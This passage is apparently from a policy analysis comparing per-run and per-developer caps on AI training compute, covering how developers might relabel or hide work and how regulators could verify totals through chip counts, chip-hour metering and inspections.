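A per-developer cap of 40 units would allow all of this year's work. The regulator would not have to decide whether the abandoned attempt was a failed run, an experiment or an early part of the released model, because it would use 3 units of the allowance however it was classified.

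A per-developer cap also lets the developer offset a failure by cutting other work. If a crash in December uses up another unit, the developer can drop a unit of ablations. Under a per-run cap that counts restarts, dropping ablations would not help, and the crash would put the final run in the example over the cap because it has only 0.6 units to spare.

However, a per-developer cap puts no separate limit on the largest run. If the developer moved 90% of its budget into one run, that run would reach 36 units, four times the present one. In general:

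greatest possible growth of the final run = 1 ÷ final-run share

With a share of 22.5%, the final run could grow by a factor of 4.4 if the developer did nothing else. At the 9.6% estimated for OpenAI, the factor would be just over ten. The more a developer now spends on experiments, the larger the jump that a cap on its total permits. (If the developer releases several models, the relevant share is that of the largest one.)

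This is an upper limit, not a forecast. Before the cap, the developer could have put 90% of its compute into one run but chose not to, presumably because it valued its experiments. But the cap changes the choice. Frontier training compute has been growing four- or fivefold a year, so without a cap the developer might have bought enough chips to train a 36-unit model next year and expand its research as well.

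Under the cap, a 36-unit run leaves 4 units for everything else. If restarts took the same proportion of pre-training as before, they would use 1.6 of those, leaving 2.4 units for work that now takes 30.6. A developer could probably manage this for one year by relying on what it had learned the year before, and it could alternate between years of research and years of large runs without breaking the cap.

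The accounting period also affects how large a run can be. Erben and colleagues put the typical length of a training run at two to six months. Under a calendar-year cap of 40 units, a developer with enough chips could start a run in October, use the whole allowance by the end of December and the next year's by March, for a total of 80 units. A cap on any twelve consecutive months would limit that run to 40.

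A cap in chip-hours would let a developer concentrate more compute in one run than a cap in FLOP would. Suppose the developer has 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which can perform about 40 units in a year at 25% utilisation. If the final run reaches 40% utilisation, it takes about 15% of the chip-hours, including restarts. Moving 90% of the chip-hours into one run at that utilisation would produce a model of about 57 units, compared with 36 under a FLOP cap.

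### Both caps together

The two caps have opposite gaps, so a regulator could apply both. The table compares four ways the developer might plan its year.

| Plan | Largest run | Total | Per-run cap of 10 | Per-developer cap of 40 | Both caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accounts as they stand | 9 | 40 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| One very large run, few experiments | 36 | 40 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
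| Same final run, ten times the total | 9 | 400 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Four large models, no experiments | 10 | 40 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

(The per-run column uses the narrow count.)

When both caps apply, the per-run cap can use the narrow count with little downside. Sweeps and ablations already count against the developer's overall allowance, so there is less reason to attribute them to a particular model as well. The regulator still has to work out which jobs contributed to the same weights, but the overall allowance limits the harm from a mistake. If the developer disguised a single large run as several small ones, that run still could not exceed 40 units, whereas under a per-run cap alone it could be as large as the developer's chips allowed.

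A developer might still get around the purpose of the per-run cap by training three of the four large models as teachers and distilling them into the fourth. A rule that ignores the teachers' training would count only the fourth model's 10 units plus the compute used for distillation. The per-developer cap would not prevent this, but it would limit the teachers and the student to 40 units in total.

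The ratio of the two caps determines how much room is left for research. A per-developer cap of 12 would leave 2 units for research after a run of 10, so most developers would have to train smaller models to prepare properly. With a cap of 400, this developer could expand its experiments more than tenfold before reaching the limit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead pairs its run limit with a cluster limit, which does not cap a developer's total.

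### How developers might respond

Casper and colleagues wanted accounting standards to reduce strategic gaming, avoid discouraging work that reduces risks, and apply consistently across companies. Neither a per-run cap nor a per-developer cap does well on all three goals.

Sweeps don't count under the narrow per-run count, so a developer gains nothing by relabelling them, but it does gain by presenting part of the released model's training as something else, such as the training of a research model that it later happened to use as a starting point.

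Under the broad count, the developer could describe the abandoned attempt, the sweeps and the ablations as work on the second model or as unrelated research. This would reduce the released model's count from 19.4 to 9.4 units, although the chips had performed the same operations. The regulator would struggle to disprove the new labels, because a finding about learning rates or training data is often useful for several models.

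Moving work between these categories gains a developer nothing under a per-developer cap. It would instead want to describe development as serving customers, which the cap doesn't count. The two can be hard to tell apart, because generating synthetic data and answering customers' questions both mean running a finished model. If the developer passed off 4 units of data generation as customer traffic, it could do 10% more research than the cap allows. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition creates an incentive to design systems that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose.

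A per-developer cap also gives a company a reason to split. Two companies with 40 units each could agree that one would do the experiments and the other would train the model. Under a per-run cap alone, a company gains nothing by splitting, because each run already has its own limit. With both caps, the two companies could use 80 units between them, but neither could train a model with more than 10. The per-developer cap would also discourage mergers, since two developers at the cap would lose half their combined allowance.

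Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, considered a related case where several chip owners each contribute a few chips to a shared run so that no single owner's part stands out. He suggested treating all the owners as one. A per-developer cap could similarly count together the compute of companies that share weights or unpublished results, as well as companies with a common owner. The regulator would then need to know about research agreements between companies, which are harder to check than ownership.

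The caps also affect how much a developer prepares for a large run. Under the narrow per-run count, preparation uses none of the allowance, while under the broad count, each unit of preparation leaves one unit less for the final run. A per-developer cap discourages preparation more than the narrow count but less than the broad one. Under that cap, a sensible developer would still run a 0.1-unit sweep that prevents a failed 3-unit attempt, because it saves 2.9 units of the allowance.

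Safety experiments may not save as much compute as they use, so a per-developer cap discourages them more than it discourages ordinary preparation. This is the best argument for the narrow, auditable exemption discussed earlier.

### Checking the total

To check a total, a regulator needs to know how many chips a developer has and how long they ran. By Shavit's figures, 314 H100s, each working at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would perform 9.9 units in a year. Reaching the per-developer cap of 40 units in a year would therefore take about 1,270 chips, and a developer with fewer could not exceed it in that time, whatever it ran on them.

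This calculation isn't enough for the developer with 5,000 chips. At full speed the chips would perform about 158 units in a year, nearly four times the cap, so the regulator also has to estimate utilisation, which is difficult. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, and that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation even from physical measurements. If the regulator could estimate the total only to within 30%, its margin of error would be 12 units, more than the whole final run.

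A cap in chip-hours avoids most of this problem. Five thousand chips running all year provide 43.8 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues point out that the industry already bills in chip-hours, and that electricity meters could measure chip-hours if seals and cameras protected the meters from tampering. Erben and colleagues also favour hardware-based measurement where a rule needs only aggregate figures.

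The disadvantage is that a cap on chip-hours limits operations only loosely. If the developer raised its average utilisation from 25% to 40%, it could perform 60% more operations in the same number of chip-hours. The regulator would also have to convert newer chips into an equivalent number of H100s, or the cap would loosen with each new generation.

Even a cap on a developer's total compute requires the regulator to separate development from serving customers. The simplest way would be to require separate chips for each, but that would be awkward for a company such as Anthropic, which treats its compute as one shared resource. A cap that included customer use would avoid this, but it would leave a developer with a popular product less compute for research.

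### Checking a single run

A developer whose total compute is below the per-run cap needs no further checking, but one with a total of 40 units might have used them on one run or on thousands. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore treats measuring compute and classifying the work as separate tasks, and enforcing a per-run cap requires both.

Shavit's proposal was meant to provide the missing evidence. Occasionally, at random times, each chip would record whatever part of a model's weights was in its memory. For every record, the developer would have to produce a training transcript, meaning the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints that led to those weights. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and test whether the transcripts were genuine.

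Inspectors who know where the chips are need to make only a modest number of inspections. For a run of about 10 units and a developer with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculated that 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of detection. His formula gives about 40 a year for 5,000 chips.

Strictly, the guarantee applies to runs of at least twice the limit. Inspectors can't tell from a record of the first 10 units that the developer went on to exceed 10, and they might not find a record from shortly afterwards. To catch a run by the time it reaches 10 units, they would have to look for runs above 5, which takes about twice as many inspections.

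Transcripts are well suited to the narrow count. A complete transcript should show whether the released model started from the abandoned attempt's checkpoint, but not which ablations led the researchers to choose the final settings, because no weights passed from the ablations to the model. To enforce the broad count, the regulator would have to rely on the developer's account of its own research, perhaps checked against interviews and internal documents.

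Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a different way to show that nobody has carried out a forbidden run. The developer keeps a register of its jobs, the inspectors verify as many as they can, and the developer then shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few to have allowed a violation.

In the example, a run of 10 units at 50% utilisation takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. The developer would have to account for the other 38.2 million, or 87% of the year's total. The final run and its restarts make up only about 6.5 million chip-hours, so inspectors would mostly have to verify experiments and other models, even though the narrow count exempts them.

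The low utilisation of many experiments makes this harder. In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors assume that declared work ran efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

If the inspectors assume 50%, the developer's 40 units account for only 22 million chip-hours. The remaining 21.6 million would be enough for nearly four runs of 10 units, so an honest developer would look as if it might be hiding several runs. If they assume 25%, the figures match, but a developer that actually achieved 50% could hide another 40 units.

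Baker and colleagues recognise the risk of false alarms. They suggest estimating the best utilisation achievable in practice for each kind of work, and helping developers reach it. This seems more feasible for a few large runs than for thousands of small experiments, each with its own code.

Limiting the connections between chips could reduce the inspectors' work. Scher and Thiergart discuss groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and slow links to the outside. They propose these mainly so that chips can run finished models but can't be used for large training runs, though small experiments could use them too. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would need more than six years to perform 10 units. A developer could run its smaller sweeps and ablations on such groups so that the inspectors could concentrate on the main cluster.

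This would not work for experiments that need more than 128 closely connected chips. Scher and Thiergart also warn that advances in distributed training, which spreads a run over weakly connected chips, could make the restriction ineffective. And it doesn't limit a developer's total compute, since the developer could have any number of groups.

Inspectors might also identify jobs without seeing any code. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports almost perfect detection of ordinary training but less reliable results when an operator disguises it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that when a developer splits a run among several cloud providers, detection depends on each provider classifying its own customers' jobs correctly. Recognising a job as training also doesn't settle how to count it, because an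 ablation and a final run are both training.

Methods for checking totals are closer to usable. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that registering and physically counting chips would take less than a year to set up, and that partial re-running would take one to five years. In partial re-running, a data centre that both sides trust repeats parts of a declared job to confirm that it took place. A year later, Baker and colleagues still described many verification technologies as not yet built or stress-tested.

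Both studies focused mainly on governments that might cheat on a treaty. A national regulator could demand invoices and job logs from companies and punish false reports, so it could probably enforce a per-run cap domestically before the technology was ready for use between rival states.

### Hidden chips and small developers

Neither cap works on chips the regulator doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that finding hidden chips is the first task to become unworkable as a compute limit falls. Monitoring known facilities gets more expensive but remains feasible, because inspectors can check each chip.

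They cite evidence that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The 5,000 chips in the example would fall below that level. A hidden cluster of about 1,300 H100s at 50% utilisation could complete a 20-unit run in a year. That is twice the per-run cap and would add 50% to the developer's permitted total.

Caps this low would therefore depend on tracking new chips from the factory and finding those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest belong to known smaller companies or to owners in China, but hundreds of thousands or more have no known owner.

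The number of chips in the world also affects Shavit's plan to treat all owners as one. He estimated that 232 inspectors could cover ten million chips and detect runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere, fewer than the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Twice as many chips of the speed he assumed would require about twice as many inspectors, still a small organisation by the standards of the AI industry. The estimate assumes that the chips have the necessary recording features, which many older ones lack.

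Small developers would need little evidence to show compliance with either cap, an advantage that Heim and Koessler see in compute-based rules generally. A developer with 300 H100s could not break either cap in a year, so a count of its chips would be enough to show compliance. A developer with 1,000 H100s still could not exceed 40 units in total, but it could in principle complete a run of more than 10, so only the per-run cap would require it to provide evidence about its jobs.

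Shavit would also like to exempt some chips used for education and small-scale research, where compliance could be prohibitively expensive. This is fairly safe under a per-run cap if the exempt chips cannot work together on a large run. Under a per-developer cap, a large company could use exempt chips to do more computing than its cap allows, so the exemption would have to depend on the company's size rather than the experiment's.

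An equal cap would restrict large developers much more than small ones. A laboratory that now uses 4 units a year could expand tenfold, while the developer in the example could not expand at all. Governments could instead set each developer's cap as a percentage of its past compute. That would restrict all developers proportionally, but it would preserve the leaders' advantage and give every developer a reason to use as much compute as possible before the rule took effect.
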